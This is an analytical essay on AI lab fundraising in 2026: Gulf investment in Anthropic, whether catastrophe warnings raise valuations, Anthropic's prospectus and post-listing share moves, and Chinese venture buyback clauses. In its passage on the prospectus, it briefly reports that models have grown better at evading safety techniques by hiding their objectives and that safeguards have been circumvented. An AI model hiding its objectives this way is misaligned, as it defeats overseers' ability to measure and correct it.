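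Son's pitch is almost entirely about the benefits of ASI. In his letter, he describes it tutoring children, looking after patients and doing dangerous jobs. He says it must be in harmony with human morality and people will be happier if they use it in the right way, but he doesn't discuss what happens if they fail. Constellation Research's *The world according to Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son* quotes him telling shareholders that calling AI a bubble is "an insult of AI", and describes the meeting as having "a dash of delusion".

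### Gulf money and talk of democracy

Few investors can invest as much as labs now want, and several of those who can are governments. Some of this state money comes from outside the Gulf. GIC, one of Singapore's state funds, jointly led Anthropic's funding round in February 2026. Gulf money attracts more criticism because the governments behind it are authoritarian and Anthropic says authoritarian governments must not lead in AI.

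Amodei told staff in a July 2025 Slack message that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, even though this would "enrich dictators". WIRED obtained the message, and The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes the main passages. Amodei estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to offer, and thought it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier" without it. He was not thrilled, but thought it was difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

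Anthropic had previously turned down Saudi money, according to the news site The American Bazaar, and Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, calls the new policy an ethical reversal. Refusing a rich investor is a credible signal because it costs the company money, and Anthropic stopped refusing when the cost rose. It did, however, keep its message about democracy.

MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, co-led Anthropic's February 2026 round, in which Qatar's sovereign fund also took part. MGX also co-led OpenAI's March round and invested in Anthropic again in May. Its chair, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is also the emirate's national security and intelligence chief. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) cites reports and research linking him to the surveillance and hacking of dissidents. It also describes MGX's stake in Anthropic as probably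 small and its influence as probably limited.

Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. Platformer, a technology newsletter, quotes his more specific worry that autocrats now need humans, who sometimes refuse, to carry out their orders, and that AI would remove this limit. In May 2026, the month of MGX's second investment, Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that America and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments like China's. The Intercept points out that Anthropic did not mention in the paper that an authoritarian government owned part of the company. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the investment makes the argument look like a cynical policy position rather than a sincere passion for democracy.

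A reasonable reply to Tokson is that if democracies need to lead, and leading costs more than democratic investors will pay, then selling an autocracy a small stake could help democracies lead. Amodei made most of this argument in his memo, but he also conceded the main objection to it, that the investment would give an authoritarian government "some soft power" over Anthropic.

The reply was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Ten investors led or co-led Anthropic's $65 billion round in May 2026, and MGX was not among them. Anthropic would very likely have stayed at the frontier without MGX's contribution.

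None of this shows that Gulf investors changed what Anthropic says. Amodei condemned authoritarian AI in general terms before he took their money, and Anthropic did so again afterwards. A harder test would be whether it criticises the Emirates by name. Its May paper took its examples from China, but Anthropic had other reasons to concentrate on China, including the competing labs there.

MGX doesn't seem to choose labs by their message either. Altman had promised in May 2025 to make sure "democratic AI wins over authoritarian AI", and MGX backed both his company and Amodei's within two months. MGX probably bought shares in both rivals to own a piece of whichever one wins. It may also want to use the technology, since The Intercept found internet records suggesting that MGX has set up access to Claude for its staff.

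### The case that investors now pay for revenue

A simpler explanation for the large funding rounds of 2026 is that the labs were selling a lot of AI. Run-rate revenue is what a company would earn in a year if it kept selling at its latest pace.

| Funding round | Amount raised | Valuation | Annual revenue at the latest pace | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
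| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | $24 billion | 36 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |

Anthropic's valuation rose about 2.5 times between February and May, while its revenue rose about 3.4 times. Investors were paying less for each dollar of revenue in May than in February, so revenue growth can explain the higher price without a surge of belief in AGI. Fortune (2026) called the growth unprecedented for a company of Anthropic's size. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Becomes World’s Most Valuable AI Startup at $965 Billion* also cited reports in May that Anthropic was about to make its first operating profit, which would mean it didn't need to ask investors to wait for AGI.

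Anthropic's funding announcements differ in emphasis from its writing about AI risk. In January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on whether humanity would survive powerful AI. When Anthropic (2026) announced its funding round in February, it described how many customers spent over $1 million a year and how fast its coding product was growing. In the May announcement, Anthropic (2026) promises to spend some of the money on safety research but mentions neither AGI nor catastrophe, even though its policy paper that month warned about an era of authoritarian AI.

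This difference in emphasis is only weak evidence of tailoring, since nothing in the funding announcements contradicts the essay. Anthropic's chief executive had published it a few weeks earlier, so anyone investing billions in the company could read it. The announcements are also partly advertisements to customers, who want to know whether the product works.

Some investors still cared about more than this year's sales. Situational Awareness LP, which took part in the May round, belongs to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who became known for arguing that AGI was plausible by 2027. In the same announcement, Marc Stad of Dragoneer, one of the lead investors, said that Anthropic was helping to "pull forward" the future. Investors paying 21 times revenue must also expect much more growth, though not necessarily AGI.

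It is hard to tell whether investors are paying for revenue or for AGI, because an AI that can do more of people's work should sell better. An investor who sees Anthropic's sales more than triple in three months could reasonably become more confident of both a large ordinary business and AGI.

Suppose the invented lab's sales grow until its ordinary business is worth $900 billion instead of $100 billion, while the AGI outcome is still worth $10 trillion and has a 5% chance. The lab is then worth $1,355 billion, and raising the chance of AGI to 6% adds $91 billion. That is nearly as many dollars as before, but only 7% of the lab's value instead of 17%. If bad news about sales leads investors to cut their estimate of the ordinary business by a tenth, the lab loses about $86 billion in value, compared with less than $10 billion when it was small. An executive in this position still gains when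 investors believe in AGI, but she has a strong reason to talk about customers first.

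## Does warning of catastrophe help American labs raise money?

Critics of the AI industry think executives can get investors to believe in AGI by warning of catastrophe, as well as by promising cures for diseases. They argue that a product that might kill everyone must be extremely powerful, and that investors pay for power. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) extends the argument to customers, reasoning that an AI that can wipe out civilisation can surely handle work emails. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, thinks companies with such enormous valuations need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, because it is hard to see what else investors would be paying so much for.

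In 2021, before the current alarm about AI, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and turns them into warnings of disaster. The critic means to attack the company but ends up repeating its advertising. Vinsel mostly had outside critics in mind, but an AI lab can make both the boasts and the warnings itself.

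Some critics also think the boast is false. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that the warnings are part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power". According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she thinks the warnings distract people from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport calls issuing such warnings "doom trolling" and says labs choose to do it.

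Serazio's version is harder to answer because he doesn't accuse anyone of lying. He allows that the risks may be real and says the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not". To refute him, even an executive who proved that she believes her warnings would have to show that they don't lead investors to pay more.

The timing of the labs' warnings has encouraged suspicion. Within two weeks in early summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published warnings that AI was advancing too fast, released their most powerful models so far and filed confidentially to go public (Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*).

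### How much a warning could be worth

The invented lab from the previous section was worth $595 billion, with a 95% chance of becoming an ordinary $100 billion company and a 5% chance of building AGI and being worth $10 trillion. Suppose its chief executive gives a frightening speech. Investors now think AGI has a 6% chance, but they also think there is a 10% chance that everyone dies and the shares are worth nothing. The lab's expected value is

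0.90 × (0.94 × $100 billion + 0.06 × $10 trillion) = $625 billion.

By telling investors that the invented lab might help cause human extinction, she has raised its value by $30 billion. The speech would raise the lab's value as long as investors put the chance of extinction below about 14%. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. If investors put it at 25%, the lab would be worth only about $520 billion.

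Even this may exaggerate how much the risk of extinction should deter an investor. If she bought shares in a supermarket chain instead, extinction would make those worthless too. Comparing the two investments only makes sense in futures where people survive, and in those futures the lab is worth $694 billion, the same as if nobody had mentioned extinction.

But the calculation assumes that extinction is equally likely whether the lab succeeds or fails, whereas the people giving the warnings think that advanced AI would cause it. If half the futures in which the lab builds AGI end in extinction, the lab is worth $394 billion, far less than before the speech. Counting only the futures with survivors raises this to just $406 billion, because extinction now happens only in futures where the lab would have made its fortune. The speech then raises the lab's value only if investors think that fewer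 than about one in six of the futures in which it builds AGI would end in extinction.

She could also have promised cures instead. If that moved investors from 5% to 6%, the lab would be worth the full $694 billion, and she wouldn't have to raise the prospect of death. So a warning is the better pitch only if it convinces people who would ignore a promise. It might, because it sounds like an admission, just as a car dealer who says a car is too fast for most drivers is more believable than one who says it is very fast.

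In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his optimistic essay of October 2024, Amodei explained why he had mostly talked about risks until then. One reason was that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about the benefits of AI.

A warning makes a speaker more credible only while listeners think that the admission hurts the speaker. Investors who have read Serazio will suspect that a warning is a sales pitch, and should then discount it as they would a promise. If Serazio is right and becomes widely believed, warnings should stop helping labs raise money.

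### Labs that raise money without warning anyone

If frightening people were an easy way to raise money, most labs that need outside investors would do it.

| Lab | Does it rely on outside investors? | Do its leaders warn of catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, often |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceX's AI division | Yes | Musk has, but it is not a regular company message |
| Mistral (France) | Yes | Not in comparable terms |
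| DeepSeek | Since 2026 | Not in comparable terms |
| Google DeepMind | No, Google pays | Hassabis signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk |
| Meta | No, Meta's profits pay | Not in comparable terms |

A lab's need for money is a poor predictor of whether its leaders warn of catastrophe. Hassabis signed the statement although Google was funding his lab, while Mistral and DeepSeek have raised money without comparable warnings. Meta fits least well with the idea that fear is good marketing, because Yann LeCun, for years its chief AI scientist, ridiculed people who worry about extinction. But the comparison covers only seven labs, and some entries in the last column are judgement calls, so it could easily miss a modest effect.

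The argument that everyone would copy a pitch that worked also has a gap, because a pitch may work only for a lab whose reputation supports it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and built a company with a reputation for safety. The State of AI, a small news site, describes Anthropic's warnings as product differentiation. Meta would gain little from the same words after LeCun's remarks. So the comparison counts against the idea that warnings help labs in general to raise money, but leaves open whether they help Anthropic.

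A second common reply relies on the timing of Amodei's essays, which doesn't show whether he thinks investors prefer optimism or warnings. He published *Machines of Loving Grace*, which discusses curing diseases and ending poverty, while Anthropic was looking for money, and the reply is that this would be odd if he believed that fear attracted investors. But he also published a long warning, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on January 26, 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*), and Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round the next month.

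Amodei's earlier career is more informative. He says he was working on AI's risks by 2016, well before Anthropic existed, so the company's need for money can't have given him the idea that AI is dangerous. That need could still have affected how often he mentions the danger, or investors could have chosen him because of his concern.

Labs' promotional material is also relevant. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In those he describes, AI organises book clubs and writes children's fan letters. This is evidence against his own argument, at least for consumers, because companies pay a lot for a 30-second commercial and could use it to hint at terrible power if they thought that sold AI. Anthropic's funding announcements in February and May similarly said a lot about customers and nothing about catastrophe.

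### What investors told Axios

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote a post backing a researcher who had resigned from the company in protest. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people saw his post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares.

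Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked people in finance whether they cared. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said "No" and explained that whether a company will end civilisation isn't necessarily a question that comes up in his meetings. If investors don't raise the subject, they can't be doing much to reward or punish what executives say about it. S&P is best known for rating debt, however, and shareholders have more reason than lenders to be interested, because a lender gains nothing extra if a borrower becomes worth $10 trillion.

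Mandeep Singh, who runs technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, came closest to supporting the critics. He said the focus was on revenue and that the danger, if anything, helped the labs. He reasoned that if AI is that dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy it to defend themselves, so spending that was once optional becomes compulsory. He also thought the publicity was what a company wants during a roadshow, the meetings where it pitches its shares to investors before a listing.

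This mechanism differs from the one in the frightening speech because it works through ordinary sales and doesn't require belief in AGI. It could be just as valuable to a lab that already sells a lot. For the version of the invented lab with much larger sales, fear that made its ordinary business 10% more valuable would be worth nearly as much as an extra percentage point of belief in AGI.

But a bank buys protection because it fears hackers. It can't buy protection from extinction, so Hubinger's 10% gives it no particular reason to become a customer. A lab that wanted to profit in the way Singh describes would do better to warn about hacking than about extinction.

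Other investors saw drawbacks. Paul Kedrosky told Peck that opinion was "all over the map", and that some investors feared the talk would lead the White House to take a share of the company. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, found it telling that Anthropic's own founder had put a number on the danger. As an investor, though, he worried far more about something like the faulty update that wiped out a good part of the market value of CrowdStrike, a security company.

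Their answers suggest that extinction was a minor issue for people deciding what the shares were worth, even in a week when the news covered it heavily. But there were only four of them, and a reporter chose them. They also had no particular reason to know how they would react to an executive who never mentioned danger, since every investor in Anthropic has heard the warnings.

### Altman's decision not to list

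On September 11, 2026, Altman told Fortune that the safety situation made this an "ill-advised moment to go public", and he ruled out an OpenAI listing in 2026 (Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). If alarm about AI helped labs sell shares, the alarm that month should have made it a good time to list.

He said OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in the interest of its business and shareholders, and that the company had discussed pausing at new levels of capability. He was happy to delay the listing to do what safety required. An executive who thought that danger, or expensive responses to it, attracted investors would have less reason to delay a listing while dealing with it.

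Safety may not have been the main reason. The New York Times had reported in June, before the September alarm, that OpenAI was leaning towards waiting until 2027. According to Ma, a top consideration then was the listing of SpaceX, whose shares jumped and soon tumbled. Markets were still choppy in September because of the war with Iran. If OpenAI had mostly made up its mind over the summer, Altman gave up little by citing safety in the autumn, and safety was a more flattering reason than market conditions.

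OpenAI's attempts to raise private money since then weaken the critics' case. By early December it had cut its target from $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to a Financial Times report cited in MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026). Investors were worried about OpenAI's valuation and its ability to raise cash, and Anthropic's huge share sale had added to the pressure. Altman had spent much of the autumn warning about superintelligence. Both companies were issuing warnings but only OpenAI was having trouble raising money, so the warnings can't explain the difference, though the companies' finances might.

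### What Anthropic told shareholders about extinction

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the legally binding document that describes a company to potential shareholders. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks. Nolan calls these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company about to go public.

American law gives companies good reason to be careful in a prospectus. People who buy the shares can sue if it misstates an important fact or misleads them by leaving one out. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the officers who sign can be liable too, unless they can show that they checked properly. An essay on Amodei's website doesn't carry the same liability. The State of AI concludes that Anthropic used to have unusually little to lose by discussing existential risk, but that a prospectus is different.

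That is only half right, because the law mostly punishes companies for saying too little about what could go wrong, which makes a promise in a prospectus much riskier for the company than a warning. Including an unlikely risk adds a paragraph, but if the company leaves it out, it happens and the shares collapse, the company may face a lawsuit worth billions. Its lawyer will therefore include that risk and almost any other she can think of. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, discourages generic warnings and requires a summary when the risk section passes 15 pages, but writing a summary is little work for the legal protection the warnings give.

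Public fear of extinction could expose Anthropic to lawsuits before any catastrophe happened. That fear could lead to new rules or lost customers, the shares could fall, and shareholders could then ask why Anthropic hadn't mentioned a risk that its own safety staff were discussing on social media. In *How do you price the end of the world?*, Hoffman and Goswami (2026) were already considering in September which risk factors the labs might need to disclose now that this fear had become mainstream. After Hubinger's post, Anthropic's lawyers would probably have wanted the word "existential" in the document whatever Amodei thought about marketing.

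The wording fits this explanation. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes a long passage in which Anthropic says that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers don't take appropriate precautions. Anthropic doesn't make that claim in its own voice there, so its statement would be true even if all its executives thought those people were wrong. The passage also gives no probability.

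Some of the more specific statements are harder to dismiss as boilerplate:

- Anthropic's most capable models have already shown abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons.
- People have circumvented its safeguards and may do so again.
- Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure how well they share human aims may decline.
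- The insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

Any of these could put off a corporate customer, and few other companies could copy them into their own reports, so they are better evidence of what Anthropic believes than the sentence about extinction. But the lawyers also had a legal reason to include them, because American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing something as merely possible when it has already happened.

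Zvi Mowshowitz read the same document and thought Anthropic was playing the danger down "quite a lot". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complains that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic mostly treats keeping AI under control as a routine problem. He thinks the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible.

He and Nolan are using different standards. Anthropic's prospectus is extraordinary compared with a software company's, but mild compared with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. Amodei has given odds of up to 25%, and Hubinger has said that there is no plan. The comparison with their statements is the one that matters for the fundraising claim, because the speaker is roughly the same and the audience is different. Anthropic described the danger less vividly when it was about to ask the public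 for tens of billions of dollars than when it wasn't asking for anything.

The prospectus was much livelier about AI's promise. Near the start, Anthropic wrote that AI could bring cures for major diseases within reach and that it would change the economy more than electricity or the internet. By Mowshowitz's reading, the core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Five weeks later, Amodei publicly called for a limit on the same process. The two views are compatible, since a company can fear losing a race and still want limits on everyone in it. But shareholders mostly heard about the need to win, while the public mostly heard about the need for limits.

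He also understood from the document that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company but would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. At the end of November, Anthropic delayed a training run on its own. It may have changed its mind, or it may have understated to investors what it was prepared to do because it expected them to dislike the cost.

This looks like tailoring in the opposite direction from the one critics allege. The evidence is only moderate, because lawyers also make documents sound duller, and only a careful count of passages could show how much of the difference is due to them. Anthropic's legal form may also have made it cautious, by giving it an incentive to sound like an ordinary business. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines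 to watch* (2026) had suggested in June that this could make some investors value the shares less.

### The listing and the rise on November 30

Investors were not put off. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on November 18, above its earlier range of $70 to $78. The offering of 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion, about $4.9 billion more than it would have at the top of the range.

This shows that a company can talk frankly about extinction and still sell shares, but not that the talk helped. Buyers had plenty of other reasons to want the shares. Anthropic's revenue had grown 45% in three months to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, and Mowshowitz calculates that the company was profitable, with $131 billion in hand before the sale.

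The price then swung widely. On November 19, the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, while the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 2.3% (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026)). In the following days, the shares traded as low as $73.85.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and its alignment with human intentions. Anthropic's shares rose 15.86% that day to $106.45, their highest close so far. This added about $190 billion to its market value, according to 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*.

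| Trading day | Anthropic's close | Anthropic's change | Nasdaq Composite's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 19 | $97.17 | +17% (from the $83 offer price) | −2.3% |
| November 27 | about $92 | +10.98% | +2.31% |
| November 30 | $106.45 | +15.86% | +1.45% |

The overall market explains little of the rise. The S&P 500, a broader index of large American companies, gained 0.65%, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) notes that six of the index's 11 sectors fell. If Anthropic had matched the Nasdaq, it would have gained 1.45%, about 14 percentage points less than it did.

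The delay may not explain all 14 points. 정 reports that some people in the market thought the safety measures had increased trust in the company. But Anthropic had also beaten the Nasdaq by almost nine points on the previous trading day, November 27, before Amodei had announced anything (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026)). In the four sessions before that, it had lost about 15%. Researchers who study how share prices react to news usually start by measuring how much a share moves on ordinary days, often over several months. Anthropic had been trading for only six days, none of which looked ordinary, so there was no such baseline.

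There was other news on November 30. Reuters reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, and rumours of such a breakthrough had circulated all weekend. Shares in the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks rose by 11.9% and 10.1%, although neither had delayed training a model. Investors may have decided that Anthropic's AI was even better than they had thought, or that everyone would need to spend more on security. If so, that would support Singh's argument that danger sells AI, but the danger was a specific flaw that someone could pay to fix, and the evidence was a reported discovery rather than an essay.

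Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 7.35% after analysts at Jefferies praised its latest model. AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) describes several big AI companies recovering earlier losses. Some buyers probably just thought Anthropic was cheap after a bad week.

The timing within the day doesn't settle it either. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares were up roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. More than half of the day's gain came later. Investors might have needed a few hours to take in a 4,000-word essay, or they might have been reacting to something else.

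Even if the delay caused a large part of the rise, we wouldn't know what investors liked about it. They could have inferred that a model needing this much protection must be very powerful, as the critics would predict. Or, like Malek, they could have welcomed a lower risk of theft or a disastrous malfunction. They could also have been relieved that the delay was so short. Ygal Arounian, an analyst at Wedbush, didn't expect it to have a material effect on revenue and wrote that short delays were already built into expectations, according to MarketWatch.

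Share prices also react only to news, and Amodei's worries about AI were hardly new. He had voiced them in January and September, so any effect of those warnings was already in the price. The price move on November 30 could at best measure the value of a delay and some new policy proposals. It can't show what Anthropic would have been worth if Amodei had spent five years talking only about cures.

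The rise also makes it harder to say whether the delay was a costly signal. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, which is a sacrifice for a company in a race. Critics still think these steps are too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down.

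If announcing a delay reliably raised share values by $190 billion, a lab with no safety worries would want to announce one too. But Amodei's sincerity should be judged by the cost he expected when he made the decision, and he had no good way of knowing that the shares would go up.

The timing of the announcement is some evidence that Amodei did not expect investors to love the delay. Anthropic disclosed it eleven days after its shares began trading, although the training run had been due to start in November. Each extra dollar on the offer price would have brought the company another $956 million, so executives who thought the delay would attract investors had a strong reason to reveal it before the sale. They may not have decided in time, and lawyers tend to discourage dramatic announcements just before a listing. But Amodei published his September essay calling for a slowdown while Anthropic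 was preparing to sell shares, so the lawyers evidently did not stop him from discussing the subject.

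## What Chinese investors reward, and whether state money explains restraint

A Chinese founder seeking money for AGI research can ask technology companies, venture funds and stock-market investors, much as an American founder can, but she can also ask a city government. Even if she doesn't, the state may indirectly own part of her company, because it supplies much of the money in Chinese venture funds.

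Chinese investment contracts are hard on founders who fail, and officials have to answer for losses, so they dislike gambling with public money. This could explain why Chinese executives sound more restrained than Americans, if founders who depend on officials talk about useful products and play down AGI to reassure them. But Liang Wenfeng told investors in 2026 that DeepSeek cared about nothing except AGI, and he then received almost 30 billion yuan (over $4 billion) from state investors.

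### Who pays for Chinese AI

Large technology companies are major backers of the best-known labs. Alibaba funds its Qwen models itself. Technology companies have supplied about 42% of the money DeepSeek has raised, according to *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (智东西, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Tencent alone has invested 20 billion yuan.

Private venture funds invest too. Monolith, for example, put 3 billion yuan into DeepSeek in June 2026 and another 7.5 billion in October. But a private manager in China may be investing a government's money. Fortune (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that state-run funds came to account for about 80% of the capital in the market after many foreign investors left.

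The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) advised on about 250 venture and private equity deals in 2025 and found state-linked investors in nearly 40% of them. This figure is lower than Fortune's, but it is a share of deals rather than of money, and it includes deals where the state owns only a minority of the investor. The share was over half in onshore deals, where the start-up raises money through a company registered in China. That implies a share of no more than about a fifth in offshore deals, which mostly go through a company in the Cayman Islands.

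Local governments have their own reasons to invest. Graylin reports that superiors assess regional leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation, and social stability. A lab that spends ten years on research and hires few people does badly on most of these measures, though it could do very well on innovation. Cities also offer labs office space, some computing power and introductions to senior officials, and founders often value the introductions most.

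The central government's national AI fund has invested in DeepSeek twice. State-owned telecoms companies, brokers and insurers also invest, and they have their own shareholders and businesses to consider. A city fund that wants a local employer and a telecoms company that wants better software may both count as "the state" in the statistics.

Founders can also sell shares to the public. Shanghai's STAR Market accepts unprofitable companies, but investors there pay less relative to earnings or sales than investors abroad do. Beijing is reluctant to see its leading companies list in other countries, so Hong Kong is the main route to foreign money. Zhipu and MiniMax, a Shanghai company that makes chatbots and video tools, both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

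### The buyback deadline

Many Chinese investors protect themselves with a redemption clause, which makes a company or its founder buy back the investor's shares if the company misses a target. The usual target is a stock market listing by a certain date. Suppose a fund invests 100 million yuan in a start-up that has to list within five years. If it missed the deadline, the start-up or its founder would owe the fund about 140 million yuan at 8% simple interest, the average in Han Kun's deals.

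| Han Kun's deals in 2025 | Onshore | Offshore |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with a redemption clause | 87% | 66% |
| Of these, a missed listing deadline triggers it | 81% | 89% |
| Of these, only the company has to pay | 10% | 34% |

Other sources give higher estimates of how common the clauses are. Caixin (2024), a Chinese business magazine, cited an estimate of 90%. Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025*, a legal guide, put the figure at over 90% and found that about two thirds of the clauses made founders personally liable. Han Kun's overall figure of 80% was its lowest in nine years. The firm attributes this partly to more of its clients now investing in American start-ups, where the clauses are unusual, and partly to founders learning from well-publicised disputes to resist them.

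Wang Ronghui, one of the founders in those disputes, ran a chain of childcare centres that struggled during the pandemic. She said her investors had promised verbally never to enforce the clause, and she now owes them millions of dollars. Slashdot's *Chinese Venture Capitalists Force Failed Founders On To Debtor Blacklist* quotes her account from the Financial Times, which also noted that such clauses are relatively rare in American venture investing.

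Investors recover less through the clauses than this suggests. They win more than 80% of the court cases but seldom get all their money back, according to Caixin's *Why China's Venture Capital Buyback Safety Net Is Fraying* (2026). Even so, a founder can be ruined by a debt that she only partly repays.

To see how this could discourage AGI research, imagine a founder who owns half of her start-up and has taken that 100 million yuan. If she concentrates on research, the company has a 10% chance of being worth 20 billion yuan and a 90% chance of failing. If she builds an ordinary product, she has a 60% chance of listing the company at 1 billion yuan. On average, her half is worth 1 billion yuan if she chooses research and 300 million if she chooses the product.

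If the founder were personally liable for the buyback, research would still be worth much more on average, at 874 million yuan against 244 million for the product. But she would have a 90% chance of owing 140 million yuan that she doesn't have, compared with 40% if she built the product. Most people would build the product. An American founder without a redemption clause who failed would lose her company and have to look for a job, but she wouldn't owe investors a buyback.

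The clauses that Han Kun describes are a good reason to expect fewer long research projects, but a weaker reason to expect less talk about AGI. They set a deadline for listing, and a company doesn't need profits to list in Shanghai or Hong Kong. If a founder's best chance of listing by next year is to convince stock-market investors that she will build AGI, the deadline gives her a reason to talk about it more.

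The clauses also vary too much to explain the behaviour of a whole industry. Gunderson Dettmer's *Head of China Practice, Zhen Liu, Interviewed by Mergermarket* (2025) quotes a lawyer who said that 99% of the offshore deals she had done did not make founders personally liable, though a few dollar investors had begun to ask for this. Private investors use the clauses as well as state investors, so whatever effect they have can't be attributed to the state alone.

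Some contracts let investors demand their money back if the company loses a key licence or if a change in Chinese rules makes its business illegal. A founder who angers a regulator could then owe money to her private investors too. She would have a reason to be careful about what she says even if none of her shareholders were officials or minded talk of AGI.

### Officials who have to explain losses

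If a venture fund puts 10 million yuan into each of ten companies, and nine go bankrupt while the tenth returns 200 million, the fund has doubled its money. An official responsible for the same investments would have to explain nine losses of public money, even though the tenth investment succeeded.

An unnamed Chinese innovation expert complained to the Financial Times in 2024 that "now VC firms have to explain to the state why their companies failed", as quoted by Fortune. State-run funds were also asking managers to guarantee returns, which pushed the managers towards safe investments or Beijing's established priorities.

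This is the best published basis for the claim that Chinese restraint reflects what state investors want, but it covers which companies get money, not what their executives say. The claim also assumes that state funds see AGI as the kind of risk to avoid and that founders change their message to suit those funds. The first assumption is doubtful because AI is one of Beijing's priorities, so an official could defend a loss on a famous AI lab more easily than a loss on a restaurant chain.

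Officials still face pressure. Shenzhen Capital Group, a large state-owned investor, had put 109.2 billion yuan into 1,825 projects by July 2024. Caixin cited the group as an example of how hard investors were finding it to get their money out. One start-up that missed its listing deadline had repaid only part of what it owed.

The government has since tried to change how its funds operate. *从扩规模到提质量* (王, 2026), an analysis by a Chinese credit rating agency, describes rules that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in June 2026. County governments may no longer set up new investment funds except in special cases, and officials are to be assessed differently. The rules also target investments that are called equity but guarantee repayment like a loan. A buyback at 8% interest can closely resemble such an investment, so the rules may eventually make redemption clauses less common. They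 were issued too late to affect what founders told investors in the spring.

If state investors cause the restraint, companies with more state money should say less about AGI than similar companies with less of it. A company's message should also become more cautious after state investors buy in.

### Zhipu and MiniMax in Hong Kong

Zhipu and MiniMax make a useful comparison because they listed on the same exchange on January 8 and 9, 2026. Both were losing several times as much money as they took in, but they had different shareholders. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and had taken money from technology companies and from funds linked to several local governments, including those of Beijing, Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. MiniMax's main backers were private, among them Alibaba, Tencent and the games company miHoYo.

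Both companies told prospective shareholders that they were pursuing AGI. Zhipu did so in its prospectus, although it would have had the stronger reason to leave AGI out if state shareholders disliked the subject.

The companies differed more in what they sold. Zhipu earned most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers, and ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* describes it as focused on state customers. MiniMax earned most of its revenue abroad, largely from consumer apps. So the two meant different things when they talked about practical uses of AI, and this would have been true whoever owned their shares.

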